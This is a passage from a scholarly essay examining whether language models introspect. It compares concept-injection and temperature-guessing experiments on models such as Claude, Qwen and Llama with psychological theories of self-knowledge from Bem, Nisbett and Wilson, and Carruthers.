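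This is a good defence of their experiment, but not of Lindsey's. Lindsey left the injection on through the question and the reply, so the vector was acting on the computation that produced the first "Yes". In that design, timing can't show whether the model recognised the injection or the vector directly caused the "Yes", because both would happen before the first token.

A failed replication is a bigger problem for the two-step account. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, a 2026 post, used Lindsey's prompt and scoring on one of the largest open models. The model never met the success criterion in 400 trials with an injection, and it gave no false alarms in 80 controls. At lower strengths it wrote coherent text without naming the concept, and at higher strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. If a general push and a leaking vector were enough,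 some strength should have produced a clear "yes" followed by the right word.

The experiment used only two vectors, for *love* and for all caps, and a version of the model with its weights stored at reduced precision, so it may have missed a setting that works. The post suggests that Anthropic's later training keeps Claude coherent under injections that make Llama incoherent. If so, the two steps could still be what happens in Claude, with Llama's text becoming incoherent before they can occur. The post also argues that strict scoring of sampled answers avoids a bias towards "yes". That claim is too strong, because a biased "yes" followed by a leaked name would count as a success under the strict rule.

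Godet has since moved away from the sceptical position. Experiments that asked small models to locate an injection worked better than Godet expected, and Godet now suspects that the models' difficulty is in putting a detection into words.

### Shiller's reproduction

Shiller returned to the subject on December 4, 2026, with a long reproduction for Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. Shiller reran existing versions of the experiment on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller found that these explanations can account for much, though not necessarily all, of the apparent introspection.

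The study also considers whether a model's denial could hide a successful detection. Models often deny having mental states because they identify as AIs, so a "no" is as hard to interpret as a "yes". An open model's low score might mean that it detected nothing, or that it learned in training to say there is nothing in it to detect.

Shiller's verdict depends partly on a stated assumption that current methods of training language models shouldn't be expected to produce introspection by default. If so, explaining much of the evidence without introspection is enough to shift the burden of proof to those who claim it. Someone who expects training to produce some self-monitoring, perhaps because it helps a model catch its own errors, could accept all of Shiller's results but give more weight to the evidence they leave unexplained.

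## The view that self-knowledge is self-interpretation

The dispute over injected thoughts assumes that people, at least, can observe their own states. Some psychologists and philosophers think people do this much less than they suppose. They argue that someone who reports an attitude or a reason has often inferred it from evidence, using the same skills they use to interpret other people. If they are right, a report can come early and depend on the state it describes, and still be an inference.

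### Attitudes inferred from behaviour

The social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1967 and stated it more fully in 1972. In one of his examples, a person asked whether they like brown bread answers that they must, since they are always eating it. Their spouse would answer from the same evidence. Bem held that people learn their attitudes and emotions partly from their own behaviour and its circumstances, but only when information from internal cues is "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Greenwald (1975) quotes this condition from a paper by Bem and McConnell.

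Bem's theory began as a rival explanation of an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, who gave people a dull task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. The people who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, arguing that people feel uncomfortable saying something false for so little money and ease the discomfort by changing their minds. Bem argued that the participants could reach the same attitude without discomfort, by noticing what they had said, seeing that $1 was too little to account for it, and concluding that they had meant it. To support this, Bem described the experiment to other people and asked them to guess a participant's attitude. Their guesses followed the same pattern.

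The match shows only that an outsider's evidence would be enough to produce the ratings, not that the participants used it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) recounts an experiment by Bem and McConnell that came closer to showing that people use such evidence. Students wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had chosen freely moved towards the essay's position. Bem and McConnell then asked them what they had thought a week earlier. The students gave their new opinion as the old one and had no sense of having changed.

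Psychologists did not find an experiment that decided between Bem and Festinger, and Greenwald argued that the two theories could not be made to give clearly contradictory predictions. *Dissonance and self-perception* proposes that Bem's theory explains behaviour that agrees with a person's attitudes, while dissonance theory explains behaviour that conflicts with them. If so, Bem's theory does not apply to the experiment it was meant to explain.

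A follower of Bem could accept Lindsey's result, a first-token "Yes" from a language model, without changing their view. Bem counted circumstances as evidence alongside behaviour, and circumstances are in place before anyone acts. Bem's condition also allows strong inner cues to inform a person directly. The "Yes" would be a clear counterexample on the simplest reading of Bem, where a person's own behaviour is the only evidence, because a report that comes before any behaviour then can't be self-perception.

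### Reasons people get wrong

Nisbett and Wilson asked whether people know why they judge and choose as they do. In one study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to prompt "Tide" when an experimenter asked for the name of a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

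When the experimenters asked about the word pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably affected them. But these reports did not match the actual influence. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number they estimated the cue had really influenced. The result was zero for some words and 244 percent for another.

In the stocking study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

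Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what. An observer who shares the theory that knit and sheerness, but not a place on a table, are plausible reasons for liking stockings will give the same answer without having touched a stocking. Choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend choices they never made, fit this account. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) reported very few differences between those defences and people's reasons for their real choices.

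Nisbett and Bellows directly compared people's accounts of their own judgments with observers' predictions. Women read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers given only a summary of each detail predicted the effects. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' predictions correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the observers did about as badly. In both cases the readers and the observers agreed closely with each other.

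Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than one an observer could give from a general description of the situation. The same standard appeared in the debate about language models nearly half a century later.

The word-pair result is weaker evidence against the students' explanations than it appears. If one student in ten says "Tide" without the cue and two in ten say it with the cue, about half of the cued students who said it would have said it anyway. For them, "my mother uses it" may be the correct explanation. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their cues may have been only part of the cause, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that position influences the decision but is not part of the process of deciding. A person could observe that process without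 knowing what had influenced it.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the best-known reply in 1980, in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They held that people accurately report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory, either by thinking aloud during a task or by reporting immediately afterwards. Errors occur when people are asked about something they never attended to, or for a general reason, because they then have to infer an answer. The interviewers in the stocking study asked this kind of question. Nisbett and Wilson partly agree, since they allow that interrupting people mid-process, after some coaching, might produce accurate reports.

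They also accept that people know the *contents* of their minds. In their view, each person has direct access to current sensations and to the focus of attention, and knows their own emotions and plans better than observers do. They doubt people's knowledge of the processes behind these contents.

A reply in Lindsey's experiment reports a content when it names *constellations* and makes a claim about the cause when it calls the thought "injected". The prompt had just told the model that experimenters inject thoughts, so a model with some access to an unusual content could get the rest of its answer from that theory. This would help explain why so few replies suggested awareness of the concept once Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt. The theory alone can't explain the replies, because the control trials supplied it too and the model still answered no. Something in the model's state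 had to make the difference, but describing it as an injected thought may well be an interpretation.

### Carruthers and the evidence inside

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further than Nisbett and Wilson. He argues that people know their own judgements and decisions through the same mental faculty they use to infer other people's thoughts from their words and actions. In his view, this faculty has no direct access to the systems that form judgements and decisions. It receives what the senses and imagination make widely available in the mind: sights, sounds, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech. People use it to infer their own thoughts from this information and from what they remember of the context. Carruthers calls this the interpretive sensory-access theory.

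Suppose the sentence "I should go home" runs through someone's head. On this theory, the person has to interpret which attitude the sentence expresses, such as a decision, a wish or an idle thought, much as they would if a friend had said it aloud. They do this so quickly that they don't notice making an inference. Carruthers makes an exception for sensory material, so a person can recognise a mental image of a house without interpreting anything.

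Carruthers cites patients in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. An experimenter flashes the word "walk" so that only the right half receives it, and the patient gets up. When the experimenter asks why, the left half, which controls speech but didn't receive the word, produces a reason, such as wanting a Coke. The patient doesn't seem to be guessing. Carruthers argues that if interpretation can feel like direct knowledge in these patients, the feeling isn't evidence of direct knowledge in other cases.

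Suppose someone at a party sits still, says nothing, and then reports having just decided to leave. On the simplest version of Bem's theory, they have no evidence from which to infer the decision, because they have not behaved in any revealing way. On Carruthers's theory, they can also draw on plenty of inner evidence, such as a silent "time to go", an image of the front door, or the knowledge that the last bus leaves at eleven. All of this comes before the report, so making the report earlier removes the outward evidence but not the inner evidence.

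Timing can't rule out self-interpretation in a language model either, because an inference could start from something inside the network rather than from the model's output. Carruthers also makes an exception for sensory material. If an injected concept is more like a sudden mental image than a belief, even he would allow that a creature with a mind could recognise it without interpretation. Nobody has shown which of the two it resembles more.

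The main opponents of this view are Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, whose account Rimkevičius (2020) contrasts with Carruthers's. They propose a monitoring mechanism that takes a belief, say that it is raining, and produces a further belief, "I believe that it is raining". The mechanism needs no evidence about behaviour and no theory of how minds work. Nichols and Stich answer the stocking study by distinguishing detecting a mental state from reasoning about its causes, and hold that the shoppers failed only at the reasoning. If detection has its own mechanism, an illness or a developmental condition should be able to damage one ability and spare the other, and they argue that some autistic people have trouble understanding other minds but not their own. Carruthers disputes the evidence and thinks the two abilities decline together.

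The psychologist Russell Hurlburt offers a different kind of counterevidence. His volunteers carry a beeper that goes off at random, and at each beep they note what was in their experience just before it. Some report a definite thought that came with no words, image or outward sign. Carruthers's faculty would seem to have nothing to interpret in such a case.

Carruthers answers that the situation often reveals the thought. If a woman is standing in front of the breakfast cereals when the beeper sounds and reports wordlessly wondering whether to buy a box, a bystander could have guessed this. Where there is no such clue, the person still knows what they were attending to a moment earlier, and they may have had a fleeting image that they have forgotten. This reply explains the supermarket cases, but it is too easy as a general defence, because if Carruthers may always suppose a forgotten image,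 no report that Hurlburt collects could count against the theory.

### A model guesses its own temperature

The clearest case of self-interpretation in a language model concerns its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The sampling step divides every logit by the temperature T before applying the softmax:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

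where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If one of two candidate tokens leads the other by 2 logits, it wins 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 79 percent of the time at 1.5. A high temperature therefore makes the text more erratic.

The logits are divided by the temperature after the network has finished its forward pass, so the activations behind the first token are the same at every temperature. Temperature can affect later activations only through the tokens that are sampled, so the model can infer its temperature only from the text it has produced.

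Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a successful guess about one's own state as introspection. Their definition, which they present as lightweight, requires only accuracy and a causal link to the state. They note that it is related to theories on which people understand themselves by turning their "theory of mind" inward.

Comșa and Shanahan's definition does exclude some reports. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it, and the description included reading the lines aloud several times. They attribute this description to imitation of human writers, with no relevant causal link to anything the model had done.

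Comșa and Shanahan then asked an older model, Gemini Pro 1.0, to estimate its temperature. It usually denied having one, so they asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered HIGH. In Comșa and Shanahan's account, the temperature shapes the style of the sentence, and the model infers the temperature from that style.

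Their aim was conceptual, and they did not measure accuracy. In one of the wrong answers they print, the model had produced "All montane african elephants prefer the grassland ecobiome" at a high temperature. It judged this output short and simple, and answered that the temperature was LOW. It based its answer on the text, which in this case led it to the wrong conclusion.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object to the lightweight definition of introspection with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The report meets the definition because it is accurate and the fever caused it, but few people would call it introspection. Zakharova makes a related objection in *Missing the Subject*, arguing that the model's evidence is public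 text, which would support a judgement about some other system just as well.

Song and colleagues tested what the temperature reports depend on. They asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. At every temperature, the models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants. The reports matched the style of the text, even when the prompt rather than the temperature had produced it.

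In a further study, Song and colleagues compared each model's judgement of its own temperature with judgements by other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. They used sentences from the two ends of the range, up to 0.5 and from 1.5 upwards. The models did no better on themselves than on one another, and accuracy was no better than chance. (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, retell this as showing that an outsider can infer the temperature, which is more than the accuracy figures support.)

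The style study is the stronger of the two. In the other study, every model performed at chance, so there was no success for privileged access to explain, and the way sampling works already rules out an internal route to knowing the temperature. The results also don't show that Comșa and Shanahan's successes were luck, because those came from Gemini Pro 1.0, which they had picked because its writing varied more with temperature. Google no longer offered that model by the time Song and colleagues ran their tests.

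### Doing better than an outsider

Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition. A model introspects when it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can be imperfect. The definition limits the third party's computation because an outsider with full access to the activations could in principle work out almost anything. The model still has an advantage if it can simply answer where the outsider would need much more computation.

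This adds a resource limit to Nisbett and Wilson's standard, because there is no practical reason to ask the model about itself if an outside evaluator can do as well with the same resources.

The two camps disagree most sharply about hidden reasoning. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could write its sentence and reflect on it in an inner monologue that the user never sees, which they would count as a minimal form of introspection. Song and colleagues reply that a third party could prompt the model for a sentence and judge it in the same way. They are right about temperature, since any sample of the model's text would do. Still, Comșa and Shanahan's proposal looks much like Carruthers's account of people, with written reasoning in place of inner speech.

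Systems without access to a model's internal states can match some of its apparent successes at introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

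Aoki and colleagues removed the public clues from a test of control. They told four open models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score, without telling them that the score came from their activations. On neutral sentences scored for positive feeling, the measured positivity rose gradually whether the score rewarded it, punished it or was random. Across all the models and datasets, the feedback had small, inconsistent effects.

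Lindsey's experiment fares better. Singh and colleagues accept that its design meets the privileged-access requirement. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by two of the researchers behind the thermometer story, credits Lindsey with demonstrating such access.

Even when a model reports its own state more accurately than an outsider could, this is weaker evidence of self-observation than it sounds. Suppose a model must say in its first token whether its sampling temperature is LOW or HIGH, and always scores LOW 2 logits above HIGH. At a temperature of 0.5 it correctly says LOW 98 percent of the time, and at 1.5 it correctly says HIGH 21 percent of the time. If the two settings are equally common, it is right in about 60 percent of trials, while an outsider who sees only the question is right in 50 percent. The answer comes before any other output and depends causally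 on the temperature, yet the network had no information about the temperature when it computed the scores. This is a case of causal bypassing, because the temperature changes how often each answer comes out without being represented in the network.

Singh and colleagues treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for the kind of introspection that interests them, a dedicated capacity to inspect hidden states. This capacity is close to Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism. Singh and colleagues remark that the inferential view is easier to satisfy. Carruthers's theory shows why the outsider test can't distinguish monitoring from inference. People who interpret their own inner speech have evidence that no outsider has, so they too will do better than the outsider, even before they speak.

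## Does the report survive when the injection stops before the question?

Lindsey's vector was still acting on the network when Claude chose its first word, so timing alone couldn't distinguish recognition from a push towards "yes". One remedy is to stop the injection before asking the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 coding model with public weights, and published an expanded version of their results in November 2026.

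### The same words with and without the injection

The experimenters write the whole conversation in advance, including the model's side. In the first message, a user describes the experiment, much as in Lindsey's prompt. The model's reply is an empty pair of curly brackets.

While the model processes these two messages, the researchers add a steering vector at every position, in layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64. The altered activations produce altered keys and values, which go into the KV cache. If the model wrote its own reply at this stage, the vector's effect would show in the text. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier version of the experiment on the vgel.me blog, the model said that it was thinking about "adorable and intelligent creatures" while a "cat" vector was switched on. A model could later read such a reply and work out that something had happened to it. Here,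 the reply is a pair of brackets that someone else chose, so the model can't work out anything from it.

The researchers then remove the vector, so the network answers with no active vector that could supply the concept's name.

Next, the ordinary network reads a second message asking whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message. It then reads the opening of a reply, "The answer is". The experimenters supply both texts too, so they are the same whether or not there was an injection.

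Finally, the researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. They don't let the model write anything, so it can't work out a likely answer in text and then report it as something it detected.

A second run, identical but without the injection, shows what the model would answer from rereading the text alone. Both runs use the same weights and the same conversation text, so any difference between the answers must come from the cached activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore don't need to argue, as Lindsey had to, that no revealing token came before the report.

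After the vector is removed, the cached values still contain the concept, so the injection can still push the answer towards "yes", but only through attention. The design therefore shows that the route from injection to answer is internal, but leaves open whether the model recognises anything along the way.

### From under one percent to forty

With the plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, averaged over nine concepts (*cats*, *bread*, *love*, *fear*, *death*, *truth*, *creativity*, *programming* and *music*). Someone who read only the model's sampled replies would conclude that it never detects the injection.

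The researchers then added a document to the first message. It explains how information moves through a transformer's cache, says the model can introspect, and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" rose from about 0.8 percent without an injection to 39.9 percent with one, a shift of roughly 4.4 logits. The document alone, with nothing injected, raised the probability by only 0.6 percentage points.

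The document may improve detection because it tells the model how it could detect injections, or because its length gives the researchers several hundred more positions to inject over. To separate these explanations, vgel.me replaced the document with meaningless filler of the same length, and also tried a version that gave the wrong place for the injection. The percentages below are for the "cat" vector, and the last column converts them to logits.

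| What the first message adds | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15% | 0.52% | 1.3 |
| Document on introspection | 0.76% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Same document, wrong place given | 3.3% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | 5.4 |

The blog post concludes from the percentages that length can't be the whole explanation, since filler got the model only to 4 percent. But measured in logits, filler moved the answer as far as the real document did, from a much lower starting point, which counts against that conclusion. For this vector, at least, the extra positions seem to strengthen the effect, while the content of the document seems mostly to make the model less sure of "no" to begin with. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues (the same team, with Pearson-Vogel under a username) say in a summary of the nine-concept results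 that filler produced a much smaller shift than the document. If they mean the shift in probability, the lower starting point could be the reason.

The wrong-place version is better evidence that the content matters. In this version, the model was told that the injection lay only between the brackets in the reply, when it actually covered both messages, and the shift fell by more than half. The blog post interprets this as a sign of real introspection. A more mundane possibility is that the model attended to the brackets, as the instructions suggested, and so drew less on the long message that held most of the altered positions.

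### How much of it is a general push?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the same control questions with and without the injection. The answer was obviously "no" for sixteen of them ("Do penguins live at the North Pole?") and obviously "yes" for eight. With an accurate description of the injection, the answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Probabilities that close to zero or one can hide a sizeable push, so *Introspection or entropy?* compares logits instead. In the blog post's figures, the "cat" vector raised the average probability of "yes" on questions with an obvious "no" from 0.001 to 0.005 percent. That is an increase of about 1.6 logits, roughly a third of the 5.0 that the same vector produced on the detection question. The estimate is rough because the figures have only one significant digit. Without those 1.6 logits, the injection would have raised "yes" on the detection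 question from 0.8 to about 18 percent, not 53. The injection does seem to push the model toward "yes" in general, but that push seems too weak to explain the whole increase on the detection question.

Questions that confuse the model, such as whether most spiders have six legs or whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon, support the same conclusion. Their answers shifted by up to 25.8 points with the accurate description, and under several versions of the prompt they shifted more than the answer to the detection question did. When an answer starts near even odds, a change of little more than one logit is enough to move it that far. With the introspection document in the prompt, however, the answer to the detection question shifted by 39.1 points, more than the answers to the confusing questions ever did.

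Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors had little effect on answers to the detection question. Over 16 versions of the prompt, they raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The exception was one version where random vectors raised it by 10.9 points, though concept vectors raised it by 45.1. The effect therefore requires a direction that is meaningful to the model, not just a disturbance of the same size.

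None of the control questions is about the altered message. To answer "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?", the model has to attend to the positions that carry the vector, which it has no reason to do for a question about penguins. The vector could therefore shift the answer to the detection question more than the answers to the controls, even if the model recognizes nothing. A fairer control would be a question about the altered message whose answer is plainly "no", such as whether it was in French.

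### Picking the concept from a list

The model couldn't name the injected concept when left to answer freely. The researchers therefore gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts, plus "no injection", shuffled the order on every trial and asked for a number. They read its choice with the logit lens near the top of the network. They measured success as mutual information, which is how much the choice tells an observer about the injected concept:

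I = Σ P(i, j) · log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ]

where i is the concept injected, j is the concept chosen, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the choices have nothing to do with the injections, I is zero. If they match every time, I is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Across 24 versions of the prompt the result ranged from 0.52 to 1.66 bits. The best version is about as informative as narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to three.

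With the accurate description and the introspection document, the figure was 1.05 bits, but the results varied widely between concepts. The model chose *programming* in 99.7 percent of the cases where that was the right answer, and *truth* in 95.6 percent. It also chose these two most of the time when they were wrong. It chose *love* in 38.9 percent of the cases where that was right, eight times its overall rate for that concept. The model almost never identified *cats* (0.4 percent) or *bread* (0.2 percent), and it chose *death* less often when that was the right answer than on average. Overall it was right about 30 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing, and nearly three quarters of its correct answers were *programming* or *truth*.

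The model failed to pick out *cats*, even though the "cat" vector had produced a "yes" more than half the time in the earlier version of the experiment. vgel and colleagues mention that, before trying identification, they had chosen the nine concepts partly because the model detected them well.

The shuffled list rules out one simple explanation, that the vector just makes the model more likely to write *truth*. That wouldn't make the model more likely to write "6" unless it had connected the vector with the sixth item on the list.

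But the model could make that connection without recognising an injection. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who have run their own concept-injection experiments, object that results like these show only that the concept persists. It stays in the cache, and when the model later reads a list containing the word *truth*, that item fits what is already active better than the others do, so its number gets a higher score. Similarly, the word pair "ocean-moon" led more of Nisbett and Wilson's students to say "Tide" without noticing its influence.

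Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They call what they measured "concept-specific intervention reporting", and say that none of their results requires a process that represents the injected state as a state. Some of their data favour this more modest reading, because identification was best under prompts where the yes-or-no answers were no better than chance. However, prompts that made Qwen-32B more likely to say "yes" after an injection also tended to make it better at picking the concept, with a correlation of 0.68. A shared mechanism could explain this, but in the two larger models they tested, the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance.

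### The signal that fades before the output

The researchers used the logit lens to track the "yes" signal across layers at the position where the model was about to answer. The injection had covered layers 21 to 42, but the signal did not appear until about layer 48. It was strongest between roughly layers 58 and 62, where it separated injected from clean runs almost perfectly under the best prompts, and it dropped sharply in the last two layers. This suggests that the model outputs "no" because late layers suppress a "yes" already present in earlier ones.

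This could mean that counting sampled replies, as Lindsey did, underestimates what models detect. The team offers three explanations for the drop but tested none of them: later training may have penalised claims of unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in the text that models learn from, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no".

The early plots on vgel.me show two separate rises in "yes". The first, around layers 46 to 52, appeared only with a strong injection and a long prompt. The second, from layer 52 upwards, appeared in every run, though it was fainter in the one with no injection. The question alone therefore produces part of the "yes" in the upper layers, so only the difference between the runs counts as evidence.

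### Other descriptions and other models

vgel and colleagues report similar shifts in Qwen-32B whether the description of the injection was true, false (the user claims to have fine-tuned the model's weights to favour a concept), vague (making a concept "more salient") or poetic (about echoes). A model that recognised what had happened to it ought to do best with the true description, but Qwen-32B did not.

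To account for false alarms, the researchers average the rate of "yes" with an injection and the rate of "no" without one, so that guessing scores 50 percent. The accurate description scored between 42 and 70 percent, depending on the document that came with it, and the vague one scored between 68 and 84 percent. But the vague question was "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" A model with a leftover concept still active could truthfully answer "yes" without any notion of having been tampered with.

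The results changed again in larger models. Llama-3.3-70B scored well with the plain prompt, at 75.2 percent, but adding the introspection document cut its score to 37.9 percent. With the document, the model said "yes" in 97 percent of the runs without an injection. The score implies that it said "yes" in only about 73 percent of the runs with one, so the injection made the model less likely to report an injection. This is hard to explain as recognition, but it is what one would expect if injections make confident answers less certain, whether the model starts out favoring "yes" or "no".

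Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, scored 55 percent with the plain prompt and between 79 and 94 percent with any document, including the meaningless filler and a cheerful text about growing vegetables on a balcony. Its best score, 96.6 percent, came from combining the false story about fine-tuning with a poetic document. The effect is therefore not limited to one model. The models' shared behavior looks more like sensitivity to a long altered context than an understanding of what the user has told them.

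All these states came from vectors that the researchers added. In one exploratory test, they instead built the first part of the cache with a different model and then let the original model answer. The different model was a version of Qwen that had been trained on insecure code and, as a result, misbehaved in many other ways. This raised "yes" by an average of 0.8 points on the detection question and 11.9 points on debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and the researchers don't count it as detection.

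The same protocol can also test an injection against what a model has been told about itself. In *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*, Kalfus (2026) first gives Qwen3-32B or Kimi K2.6 a long argument that language models cannot feel emotion. Kalfus then injects an emotion vector only while the model processes a fixed answer to an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works, and afterwards asks the model whether it felt anything.

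### Training a model to notice

If untrained models detect past injections weakly and erratically, they might lack the ability, or they might have the information but not use it reliably. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models on the task. They injected each vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way up the network. The training set covered 500 concepts and included random vectors, runs with no injection, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept.

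On 121 concepts not in the training set, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of injections and named 71.2 percent of the concepts, with no false alarms. Before training, it had detected 7.9 percent. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, reached 43.3 percent.

The main experiment injects the vector at the last position in the prompt, where the model also computes the first word of its answer, so the vector acts directly on that word, as it did in Lindsey's experiment. In a smaller test that avoids this problem, Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected at the *first* token of the prompt instead, and Gemma 2 9B still detected 88 percent of injections and named 71 percent of the concepts, with 6 percent false alarms. The injection came a whole prompt before the answer, so the information could reach the answer only through attention. A change at one position in the cache can evidently be enough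 for a correct report.

The models learned to detect only a narrow range of vectors. Gemma detected vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those it had trained on, even when the researchers had computed them by another method. It missed nearly all the others, though they were just as long. Its detection rate was 1 percent for vectors from principal component analysis, the technique Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used. Training had produced a detector for one family of directions rather than a general sense that something was wrong, which would not have failed this way.

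The researchers also traced how Gemma gets from a concept to a report. Just after the injection, different concepts change the residual stream in different directions. Over the next 13 layers, these changes gradually turn towards a common direction. Adding the resulting change near the top of the network made the model as likely to report an injection as a full injection did, while adding the original concept vector there did not. So there is an intermediate step between the concept and the "yes", which wouldn't be needed if the injection simply pushed the model towards "yes". But the researchers trained the models to say "yes" to such vectors, and a trained reflex could also include such a step.

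The reports also seem to have no effect on the model's other behavior. Steering towards a wrong answer to a factual question succeeded 39.6 percent of the time in the trained Gemma and 14.1 percent in the original. The other four models tested this way also became easier to steer after training. The original models often produced nonsense under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

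## What the early answer detects

An early "yes" may mean that the model has recognised a particular thought, or only that it has detected something unusual in its activations. Lindsey's success rate can't separate these possibilities, because a reply counted as a success only if it both reported an injection and named the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald scored the two parts separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They concluded that the models they tested detect injections without reliable access to their content.

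### Right about the injection, wrong about the thought

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other common nouns, and ran almost 88,000 injection trials over a range of layers and strengths. Claude 3 Haiku graded the replies, and the reported rates exclude incoherent ones.

At their best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 percent. They correctly named what was injected much less often, at most 13.9 percent of the time for Qwen and 12.9 percent for Llama at any layer. Neither model gave a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true rate could still be several percent.

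Injection depth may explain why the Llama figures differ from the failed replication on the same model, in which none of 400 replies met Lindsey's criterion. The replication injected between layers 70 and 100, copying the depth that worked best in Claude, while Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30. At layer 80 they found a correct name in only 0.7 percent of coherent replies. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes at most, so getting none is not very surprising.

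Qwen named an unrelated concept 4,733 times, and in 3,542 of those replies (74.8 percent) the concept was "apple", with "dog" a distant second. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent, although it makes up only about 0.003 percent of the words in a large collection of film and television subtitles. When asked to "Name a word", Qwen answers "apple" with 97 percent probability, so "apple" may be its stock example of a word. Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01 percent for the same request, and Lederman and Mahowald can't explain why it also names "apple" so often after an injection.

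They argue that if detection drew on the content of the injection, wrong guesses would tend to resemble the injected concept, as "robin" resembles "sparrow". Instead, the models guess common, concrete, pleasant things. Even with guesses of "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts.

The grading weakens this argument. Claude 3 Haiku was instructed to accept anything "in the same semantic neighborhood" as correct, including "hamburger" for *food*, so the guesses marked wrong were unrelated to the concept by definition. But the generous grading also makes the low rate of correct names more telling, because even with near misses included, Qwen got the concept right in at most one coherent reply in seven.

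### Where the name comes from

Lederman and Mahowald replaced the scripted "Ok." in the model's earlier turn with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have answered the researcher's opening explanation with just "Bread." This directly tests whether models learn about their state by reading their own output. Anyone reading the transcript would find the reply bizarre, and might well conclude that somebody had injected a thought about bread. Without an injection, neither model ever reported an injected thought. The text alone was therefore not enough to produce such a report, though the word may still have had an influence too small to show in the answers.

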